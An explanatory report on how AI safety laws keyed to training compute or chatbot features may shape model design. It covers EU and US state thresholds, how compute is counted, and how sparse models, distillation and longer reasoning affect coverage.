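# How AI safety rules written around today's model architectures may steer future system design

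## What do today's AI safety rules assume about how AI is built?

AI safety rules are laws that require companies to assess, disclose or limit the harm their artificial intelligence systems might do. Some apply to systems based on their use, such as all software that sorts job applications. Others apply based at least partly on how a system is built, such as whether its developer trained it with more than a set amount of computation or whether it holds a continuing conversation with a person. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted laws of this second kind for the most powerful models, and a dozen US states have adopted them for chatbots that act as companions.

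A legal description of how an AI system works can go out of date as engineering changes. It can also influence the engineering, because a company may have fewer legal duties if it builds its system differently. Whether that has happened, and whether it has made anyone safer, depends on how developers build AI systems and on the exact wording of the laws.

### How developers make and run an AI system

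Most leading AI systems are built on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers inside the function, often hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts the weights automatically, rather than by hand, until the model's output improves by some measure.

The first and usually the largest stage is pretraining. Developers collect an enormous amount of text from websites, books and computer code, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program then adjusts all the model's weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. After trillions of these predictions, the model can handle grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning,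 because all of these help predict text.

A pretrained model continues a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

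During inference, when the trained model is used, its weights normally stay fixed. The model produces its answer one token at a time, so a longer answer takes more computation. Many current models write out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer can therefore get better answers from the same model by using more compute during inference, without further training.

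Customers use a product built around the model. In a chat window, software passes the user's messages to the model along with the company's instructions, and it may filter the replies or store notes from earlier conversations as a "memory". In an agent, software runs the model in a loop. The model outputs a command, such as a web search or a line of code, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. The same weights can be used in a companion app, a customer-service desk and a coding agent. The laws on powerful models apply mainly to the weights and their training, while the companion laws apply to the product.

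Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, one of the figures in the laws. Ten thousand such chips running without pause would need nearly four months.

### The features that trigger each law

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model is one that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. New York legislators adopted the same definition for the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Section 1420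 Definitions*, 2026), as did Illinois legislators in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). All three states reserve the heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a threshold unrelated to model design.

The EU AI Act sets two levels of duties for general-purpose AI models. Providers of any such model must document it and have a copyright policy. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a working test for this category. As summarized in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a model meets the test if it was trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, can generate language, images or video, and is competent at a wide range of tasks. Providers of systemic-risk models have the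 strictest duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has the "high impact capabilities" of this class once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also place a model in the class by decision, whatever its compute, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all twelve state companion chatbot laws cover systems that engage users through ongoing conversation, though their definitions differ. New York's law, the earliest, took effect on 5 November 2025, according to the law firm Orrick's survey *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

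The dates in the table come mainly from the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For Illinois, the main source is Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| Rule | Design feature that triggers it | Main duties | Status in December 2026 | Source |
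|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10^23 FLOP, plus language, image or video output and wide competence | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | European Parliament |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | More than 10^25 FLOP (a presumption), or a Commission decision | Extra duties to address large-scale harm | Same dates | European Commission |
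| EU AI Act, chatbot disclosure | Direct interaction with a person | Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Applies since 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports; for large developers, a published safety framework | In force since January 2026 | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Similar to California's | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
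| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Similar, plus yearly independent audits of large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Morrison Foerster |
| Companion chatbot laws, 12 states | Ongoing, usually human-like, conversation | Disclosure, crisis referral, protections for minors | In effect in New York, California and Hawaii; the other nine start in 2027 | Tobey and colleagues |

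States are still adding chatbot laws. California's governor signed another on 10 September 2026. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the law requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors. On 28 October, New York banned a dozen "unsafe" companion features for users under 18, effective 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). These laws may not all last, because a draft bill would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

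The compute triggers assume that one company carries out a large training run, adjusts the result, and releases it as a recognizable "model". This assumption is nearly explicit in the EU guidelines. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), everything the original provider does after the large pretraining run, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's lifecycle. A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. The laws also treat training compute as the sign of danger. They don't count the compute a model later uses to answer customers, though that can also raise performance.

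Legislators knew that training compute was a proxy. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) presents 10^25 FLOP as an initial threshold for capturing the most advanced models, and Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the number when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. California's SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too. It also requires the state to review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. Reviewers must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria explain much of the appeal of a compute threshold. Training compute does fairly well on the first because engineers budget for it in advance,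 whereas dangerous abilities can't be tested until the model exists.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A law aimed at a few giant projects would by then cover a good part of the industry, including developers with much more reason to worry about the cost.

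Some parts of these laws apply regardless of how a system is built. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* sets out the EU's four risk levels for AI systems, which depend on use, so software for scoring exams or judging creditworthiness is high-risk whatever technique it uses. The high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. California's SB 53 also defines the harms that developers must look for by outcome, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. SB 53 uses architecture to determine which models it covers, but the duties it imposes on their developers are largely technology-neutral, so the pressure on design comes mostly from the coverage test.

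### Five ways a rule can change a design

*Threshold avoidance* is a change that keeps a measured quantity below a legal limit. A developer planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP might stop at 0.95 × 10^26 to stay outside the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. This is less reliable in Europe, because a model below the EU's threshold avoids only the presumption, and the Commission can still classify it by its capabilities.

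In *definition avoidance*, a developer changes a product so that it no longer fits the legal description. According to the definitions in Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), Oregon's companion law covers a system only if it retains information from earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustains a personal dialogue. A company could therefore take its chatbot outside the law by removing the unprompted questions while keeping the memory and the personal dialogue.

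A law may also favour one of two equally legal designs by making compliance easier to prove for that design. California requires a transparency report for every new or "substantially modified" frontier model, so a developer that releases one finished model a year has one report to write, while a developer that retrains its model every week must decide each week whether it owes another. Over several years, this difference in paperwork could influence engineering choices, even if neither design is more dangerous.

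An *approved method* can also become the default. European law gives a special status to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Regulators presume that a developer who follows one has met the matching legal requirement. If such a standard described one procedure for training a model to refuse dangerous requests, many developers would adopt it even where another procedure worked as well, because they would have to prove that the other one met the requirement. This is still only a possibility for general-purpose models, since the European Parliament timeline records that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any standards for them. Developers can use the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice in the meantime, but following it does not give them the same presumption.

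*Designing to the official test* means changing a system to score better on a legally recognized measurement without improving what the measurement stands for. A chatbot company might tune its product to show a crisis hotline in response to every phrase on an inspector's list, but do nothing about indirect expressions of despair. The frontier laws in the three states currently leave little room for this because they let large developers define their own thresholds for dangerous capability, and choosing a favorable threshold is an easier way to look good than redesigning a model. The EU Act is more exposed because Article 51 provides for classification by indicators and benchmarks, and a developer who knows the benchmark can train with it in mind.

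### When a developer would switch

All five routes depend on the same comparison. Suppose a developer can build design A, which carries heavier legal duties, or design B, which carries lighter ones. Let V be the value of a design to the developer before any compliance cost, with the expense of re-engineering already taken off, and let C be the cost of complying with the law. The developer switches from A to B when the saving in compliance cost exceeds the value lost by switching:

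C(A) − C(B) > V(A) − V(B)

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model trained just above a compute threshold would earn its developer $200 million and cost $20 million in compliance. A slightly smaller model, just below the threshold, would earn $190 million and cost $5 million in compliance. The developer would build the smaller model, because it saves $15 million in compliance costs and gives up only $10 million in earnings. If the smaller model earned only $150 million, the developer would build the larger one, because the smaller one would give up $50 million to save the same $15 million.

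Any avoidance of a compute threshold should show up mainly among models that would otherwise have landed slightly above it. These models face the same duties as models far above the threshold, but their developers can escape those duties by giving up much less compute. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would have to give up about a tenth of its compute, whereas one planning 10^27 would have to give up nine tenths. The overlap between laws makes avoidance less useful, since a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP falls below the thresholds in the three state laws but is still well above the one for the EU's presumption.

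Complying with the state frontier laws may cost developers little, which would weaken their motive to redesign systems to avoid those laws. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 accepts a system card, the technical document that developers commonly release with a new model, as a transparency report if it contains the required information. The fines are also small for companies this large. Morrison Foerster reports that the Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, under a law whose heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Audits, delayed releases and the exposure of trade secrets could cost more than the fines, though nobody outside the companies has good figures for them. New York's new law on chatbots and children has harsher penalties.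 Levy notes that a court case under it could end with the company having to shut down the chatbot and destroy data. This suggests that chatbot companies have a stronger motive to redesign than developers of frontier models do.

V measures value to the developer, so the formula counts harm to other people only when it costs the developer money. The smaller model in the example might be safer than the larger one, equally dangerous, or more dangerous because it escapes a risk assessment that would have caught a fault. The formula gives the same result in each case. For every example, a regulator therefore needs to know both whether the rule changed the design and whether that change made the system safer or more dangerous.

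A rule has steered a design only if the developer changed the design because of the rule. Companies also make models smaller to cut running costs and remove chatbot features after bad publicity or a lawsuit, so a change that follows a new law may have happened mostly for other reasons. The developer's stated reasons help establish the cause, as does a difference between the versions sold where the rule applies and elsewhere, or an unusual cluster of models just under a limit.

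A changed design passes the test of safety if it does less harm than the one the developer would otherwise have built. Neither compliance with the law nor the legislature's intention proves that it does. If a company stops its chatbot from asking unprompted emotional questions because of Oregon's law, the change passes the test of cause. It passes the test of safety only if users are less dependent on the chatbot, or less at risk of self-harm, than they would have been with the questions left in.

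## Which design choices lower a model's counted training compute?

A developer can stay under a compute threshold by training its model less, but this usually makes the model worse. Some designs reduce counted compute with less loss of quality, because regulators count only part of the computation that goes into them. The size of the reduction depends on the counting rules. The most detailed rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

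### What the European Commission counts

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. To determine whether a model is general-purpose, a provider counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. The provider uses a broader "cumulative" count to determine whether the model passes 10^25 FLOP, the level at which regulators presume systemic risk. This count generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities before release, with a list of exceptions.

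Several entries in the table concern synthetic data, which is text a model writes for use in training. Reward models are separate models that score attempts during reinforcement learning. The last column gives the likely effect on a developer close to the limit.

| Compute spent on | Counted? | Likely effect on design |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other parameter updates | Yes | Favours designs that need fewer operations per token |
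| Writing private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes | Discourages heavy filtering |
| Training weights that the developer later merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Yes | Removes the advantage of assembling a model from finished parts |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | Favours open datasets |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | Favours small students of large parents |
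| Training reward models and similar helpers | No | Favours moving compute into the helpers |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No | Removes a reason to test less |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No | Favours research into efficient training |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | Little effect |
| Answering users after release | No | Favours longer reasoning |

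If a developer has a model write 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, including the 90 it discards. The European Commission exempts public synthetic data from the count because a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other public text.

The exemption for evaluations is good for safety, because without it a developer at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would have a reason to skip a round of tests. The exemption for reward models is harder to judge. A developer could train a very large reward model, leave that training out of the count, and use its scores to improve a smaller model, though the smaller model's own attempts and updates would still count. Better scores can improve a model's behavior or just make it more capable, and the exemption applies in both cases.

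Training with less precise numbers doesn't lower the count, because the Commission counts every operation equally. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can still save a developer money, since chips process 8-bit numbers faster.

Providers may choose their own method of estimation if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. An earlier draft from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, was stricter. That draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), accepted approximations that changed the result by less than 5%. Under the final rule, a provider could honestly report 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.29 × 10^25. Providers must document their assumptions, which makes a deliberately low estimate risky, but the margin is wide enough to hide much of any bunching just under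 the limit.

Providers must estimate a model's training compute before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it doesn't, they must keep tracking the total, because later reinforcement learning or synthetic data generation can still push it past the threshold.

The Commission formally adopted the guidelines in November 2025, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento. The Commission has warned that the list of exemptions may change as technology does. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, despite requests from experts and EU governments.

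### What the American states count

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) counts compute from the original training run and later modifications, but has no separate rule for synthetic data, reward models or the parent model in distillation. A developer could argue that generating synthetic training data is not part of a "training run", and the statute does not directly address this.

New York's original RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, explicitly covered some distilled models. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, the Act applied to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million of compute to train, and to any model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The distillation rule would have covered quite small models. For example, if a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a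 student model that took 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $10 million. That is above the $5 million threshold, even though the model took less than a tenth of the compute in the ordinary threshold.

New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An earlier National Law Review article predicted that the amended law would still cover distilled models. But legislators adopted California's definition of a frontier model, which has no distillation clause, so they appear to have dropped that rule. If so, a distilled model now counts as a frontier model in New York only if its own training uses more than 10^26 FLOP.

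### How to estimate a training run

Most language models are built on the transformer, a design in which nearly all the work consists of multiplying numbers by the model's parameters and adding up the results. For each token, every parameter in use takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. This is the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction. During training there is also a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. It takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP per parameter. The total training compute is therefore

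C ≈ 6 · P · D

where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, but this is small for large models.

Providers can also estimate compute from their hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed the chips achieved. The AI Office tried both methods on a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens. The formula gave 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP, and the hardware method gave about 2.1 × 10^22.

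Because the formula multiplies P by D, halving a model's size and doubling its training text leaves the count unchanged. To lower the count without an equal loss of ability, a developer needs a design in which the formula omits some of the useful parameters or computation.

### Sparse models

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A sparse model, usually a mixture of experts, contains many alternative blocks of parameters called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so they add nothing to the counted training compute.

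DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

Sparse, as built: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Dense, with the same total size: 6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

Pretraining the sparse model takes a third of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption, while pretraining the dense one would take six times the threshold. Neither would reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the state laws.

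A sparse design gives more capability for each counted operation, though not 18 times more. A dense model trained on the same data with the same counted training compute as DeepSeek-V3 would have only 37 billion parameters, and would probably be a good deal weaker. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have 18 times the counted compute, but it would probably also be more capable than DeepSeek-V3, so the 18-fold difference overstates the benefit of sparsity.

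The Commission's final wording could confuse providers of sparse models. The AI Office's draft defined P as the parameters active in each forward pass, which gives the lower figure directly. The final text defines P as the total number of parameters and offers the formula only for "some dense" models. A provider that used DeepSeek-V3's total in the formula would get a count 18 times too high. Providers of sparse models can instead add up the operations in each pass or work from their hardware records, and both methods should give roughly the lower figure.

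The draft also required developers to count the training of smaller models combined through the mixture-of-experts technique. The final text no longer mentions this technique, but it still counts the training of any existing weights that go into a new model. A developer therefore does not lower its counted compute by training experts separately and joining them afterwards. Developers usually train all the experts together in one run.

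Sparse models cost less to train and run, so DeepSeek had reason to build one without any legal incentive. It released the model eight months before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The rule still gives developers another reason to choose a sparse design.

A sparse model may escape a risk assessment that an equally able dense model would have to undergo, though sparsity itself doesn't make it more dangerous. Sparsity also has a modest safety benefit, because fewer people could run a stolen or freely released copy. Whoever runs a sparse model has to keep all its experts in memory, which takes about 671 gigabytes for DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per parameter. An equally able dense model would need less memory because it would have fewer parameters in total.

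### Students of larger models

In distillation, a developer trains a small student model to imitate a larger parent. Often the parent writes text and the student trains on it. Suppose a dense student has 100 billion parameters and trains on 12 trillion tokens. Its own training takes

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

If the parent model writes some of that text privately, the developer must add the compute used to write it. Writing a token requires only a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a dense parent with a trillion parameters uses 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. The table shows the total for each source of text. All figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP, and the EU threshold is 10 in these units.

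| Source of the parent-written text | Student's training | Parent's writing | Counted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| 1 trillion private tokens | 7.2 | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| 2 trillion private tokens | 7.2 | 4.0 | 11.2 |
| 2 trillion tokens that are publicly accessible | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| 2 trillion private tokens from a sparse parent using 50 billion parameters per token | 7.2 | 0.2 | 7.4 |
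| 1 trillion private tokens, chosen from 10 trillion | 7.2 | 20.0 | 27.2 |

The student crosses the threshold once a dense parent has privately generated 1.4 trillion tokens. If the developer keeps one in ten, the student crosses it with 140 billion of them in its training data.

These differences have little to do with what the student can do. A student could learn from the same two trillion tokens and have a count of 7.2, 7.4 or 11.2, depending on whether anyone had published the text and whether the parent was sparse. Counting discarded text could also work against safety. A developer might generate many answers and throw away the false or harmful ones, but the discarded answers would raise the count and could push a model near the limit over it. Publishing the data avoids this problem and lets outside researchers inspect the data, but it also lets anyone else use it to copy the parent's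 skills.

None of the totals includes the parent model's own training compute, which the Commission's exemption removes from the count. If the parent trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 13 times the largest total in the table that stays under the threshold.

Distillation gets less favourable treatment when the student learns to match the probabilities that the parent assigns to each possible next token in existing text. The annex doesn't mention the compute the parent uses to process that text, but the general rule seems to count it, because the processing contributes to the student's abilities and the exemption applies only to training the parent. If the trillion-parameter parent processed all 12 trillion tokens, it would add 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and take the student well over the limit. A developer trying to stay below the limit would do better to have the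 parent generate a smaller amount of text.

### Whether a student is a new model

The exemption for the parent's training fits awkwardly with another part of the guidelines. In paragraph 23, the European Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The Commission responds with a broad lifecycle rule for a provider's later work on its model, and BioDiritto reads that rule as covering distillation. On that reading, when a company distils its own systemic-risk model, the student is part of the parent's lifecycle rather than a new model, and the company must cover it when assessing and reducing the parent's risks.

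Paragraph 122 supports the opposite reading, because it excludes the parent's training compute from the count "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". If the student's compute is counted separately and is below 10^25 FLOP, the student appears to be a separate model without systemic-risk duties.

One way to reconcile the paragraphs is to ask whether the student had a large pretraining run of its own. If a company deletes half of a parent's weights and briefly trains the rest to imitate the original, the student reuses pretrained weights. It therefore stays in the parent's lifecycle, and the compute behind those weights counts. A student that starts from random weights and learns from 12 trillion tokens has had its own pretraining, so it arguably begins a new lifecycle and benefits from the exemption. However, this reading gives lighter duties to the developer of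 the student that started from scratch, even if the two students end up equally capable.

The position is clearer when a company distils someone else's model. The lifecycle rule covers only work by or for the original provider, so the student model gets the exemption and is not tied to the parent model's risk assessment. A company that trains on a rival's outputs could therefore have lighter duties than the rival would if it distilled a similar student itself. The AI Office has mostly dealt with companies through technical discussions about compliance, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, so its answer in a particular case may never become public.

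Developers have good commercial reasons to distil anyway. *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a large experimental study, found that, up to a certain amount of compute, distillation beats ordinary training when the parent already exists or will teach many students. If a developer has to train a parent for a single student, ordinary training is usually better. The exemption therefore most helps companies that already have a large model or can get another company's outputs. A small company starting from nothing would rarely train a huge parent just to lower a student's counted compute.

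The effect on safety depends on what the student learns. The student is usually weaker than its parent, which reduces the harm it can do, but it is also cheaper to run and easier to copy. The developer chooses which of the parent's answers to train the student on. If the developer leaves out the parent's refusals of dangerous requests, the student may pick up much of the parent's knowledge without learning to refuse. Testing the parent would not reveal this, so someone has to test the student itself.

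### Less training and longer reasoning

A developer can also train a model with less compute and let it reason for longer when it answers. The compute used for the extra reasoning doesn't count toward the thresholds unless the developer uses the output to train a model.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates how far longer reasoning can replace training compute. The work was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, so it would fail if developers could easily make up for the missing training with longer reasoning.

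Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and by the number of tokens they used on each benchmark, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million.

The token figures give a factor of 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, although Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25. Both values fit an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that saving one order of magnitude of training compute would take one to two more orders of magnitude of inference compute.

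A smaller model also uses less compute for each token. If both models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that DeepMind researchers found efficient in 2022, the 6 · P · D formula would give the larger model about 290 billion parameters and the smaller one about 91 billion. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, reaching the same score would take 6.4 × 10^16 FLOP with the larger model and 2.9 × 10^17 with the smaller one. This is a 4.5-fold increase in inference compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the trade is more attractive than the token counts suggest.

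Training the smaller model takes 9 × 10^24 fewer FLOP, but on these assumptions its longer reasoning would use up that saving after about 40 million runs of the test. A smaller model that reasons for longer therefore suits a developer with a few valuable tasks, such as its own research, better than a company that answers billions of everyday questions.

Longer reasoning can replace only some training. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens for models from every period, although newer models levelled off at higher token counts. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given token count. The comparison is rough, because the groups contain models from different companies and dates, and newer models may have better training data and methods as well as more compute.

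A narrower comparison avoids some of this problem. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and the larger one had taken nine times as much compute to train. It scored higher at every level of reasoning on all the benchmarks Ruiloba Portilla examined. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller model did. On tau2-bench, where models act as customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more per token. A developer could therefore make up for less training with more tokens fairly easily on some tasks and hardly at all on others. The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on the hardest tasks.

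Longer reasoning helps safety by making each dangerous answer more expensive to produce. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also cap the reasoning or watch for suspicious requests. These protections are much weaker once the weights are public. Longer reasoning also makes tests less reliable, since a model that fails at a dangerous task with 100,000 tokens may succeed with a million. Developers would need to test with as much reasoning as a determined user could afford, and a training compute threshold doesn't require them to.

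### Whether training compute is still a good proxy

All three designs weaken the link between a model's counted training compute and what it can do. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker had already argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, with smaller new models often outperforming much larger old ones. On this view, fixed thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk because the relationship they assume will change.

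Ruiloba Portilla set out to test two more specific criticisms from the philosopher Toby Ord. One is that developers could move their spending from training to inference, so that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27. The GPQA figures make such a large shift unlikely. If matching a tenfold increase in training compute takes 14.4 times as many inference tokens, matching a thousandfold increase would take about 3,000 times as many, and scores would probably level off long before that. A gain equivalent to a tenfold increase is much more plausible, and would be enough for many models to avoid a threshold.

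Ord's other argument is harder to dismiss. A developer could have a model reason at length to produce better answers than it normally gives, then train a new model of the same size to give those answers directly. The developer could then repeat the process with the new model, which would reason from a higher starting point. Ruiloba Portilla found only indirect evidence about this loop. The cost of reaching a given score on a broad collection of benchmarks has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, so generating the answers for training is becoming very cheap, but whether companies use them this way can't be determined from the data.

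The EU's rule on private synthetic data partly closes this route, because the developer must count the compute used to generate every answer for training, including rejected ones. Sparse models can still generate a lot of data before reaching the threshold. A model like DeepSeek-V3 uses about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP to generate a token. Starting from 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, it could generate some 90 trillion tokens, six times its original training text, before generation alone took it over the threshold. Training on those tokens would add to the count, so the model would reach the threshold with fewer of them.

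*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the best defence of compute thresholds. It argues that compute has historically tracked capability, that developers can estimate it before they train, and that outsiders such as cloud companies can potentially verify it without seeing trade secrets. It also argues that compute tracks cost, which keeps the burden on developers with the most money, and that the alternatives do worse on these criteria.

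Erben and colleagues agree with the critics that longer reasoning, synthetic data and frequent updates have weakened the correlation between pretraining compute and capability. They say their own advice would probably have been different a year earlier. They would therefore use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, rather than to track a fixed level of capability over time.

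A threshold that moved with the industry would answer Hooker's criticism better than it answers Ord's. It could still pick out the leading models even if each new generation needed less compute for the same ability, as long as the leading developers built their models in similar ways. It would work less well if their designs differed. An 18-fold difference between the compute counts of a sparse and a dense model of the same total size is large enough to change which models are in the top 20, and distillation can also change the ranking.

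The EU's present threshold doesn't serve the purpose these experts recommend, because it stays fixed at 10^25 FLOP as frontier models advance. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. The threshold can therefore cover an unremarkable dense model while missing a more capable sparse or distilled one.

EU law has ways to correct both mistakes. The provider of a model above the threshold can seek an exemption from the systemic-risk duties by arguing that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, using evidence such as benchmark scores and architectural details. The European Commission will not accept the argument that safety measures have made the model harmless. A capable model below the threshold is harder to deal with, because its provider currently has no duty to notify anyone. The Commission can still place it in the systemic-risk class,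 but must find it first.

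## Have developers changed their designs to stay under a limit?

No AI developer is known to have said that it chose a model's size to stay under a legal limit, and no published study appears to have checked whether models cluster just below one. Most writing on the subject is about the incentive to do so. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate inference, lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a frontier-level model below a training threshold. A developer could fine-tune a smaller pretrained model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a small model into a larger one, or use more compute on inference than would normally be efficient. Developers also have commercial reasons to use each of these techniques, so their use does not show that a law caused it. Erben and colleagues warn that each legal definition of training compute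 gives developers an incentive to build architectures that comply only technically, but they do not claim that any developer has done this.

Developers have also had little time to respond. The European Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Training a leading model usually takes two to four months, plus time for planning and testing, so few models designed since August can have reached the market. Developers could have acted once EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, but the rules might still have changed.

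Some tried to change the threshold. MLex reported that France, in a document dated 20 January 2025, asked the Commission to review it urgently and update it before the duties began to apply. In November 2025 the technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the Commission had missed a chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold" in its package of amendments (Euronews, 2025). Erben and colleagues also recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. It was still 10^25 in October 2026, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026).

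These requests show that companies and governments care which models the law covers. But they are weak evidence that developers have changed their designs, because a company that expects a higher limit has less reason to build a smaller model.

### Models near the limits

The best public data come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the training compute of published models. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. It listed another 22 that it thought were below the limit but couldn't confidently rule out.

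Six of the 33 models had estimated compute between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP: Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5, Mistral Large, Pangu Ultra, GLM-4 and Aramco's Metabrain. Using a fifth less compute, or in some cases a tenth less, would have brought each of them to or below the 10^25 limit. A developer avoiding the limit would have stayed just under it, so these six models are slight evidence against avoidance.

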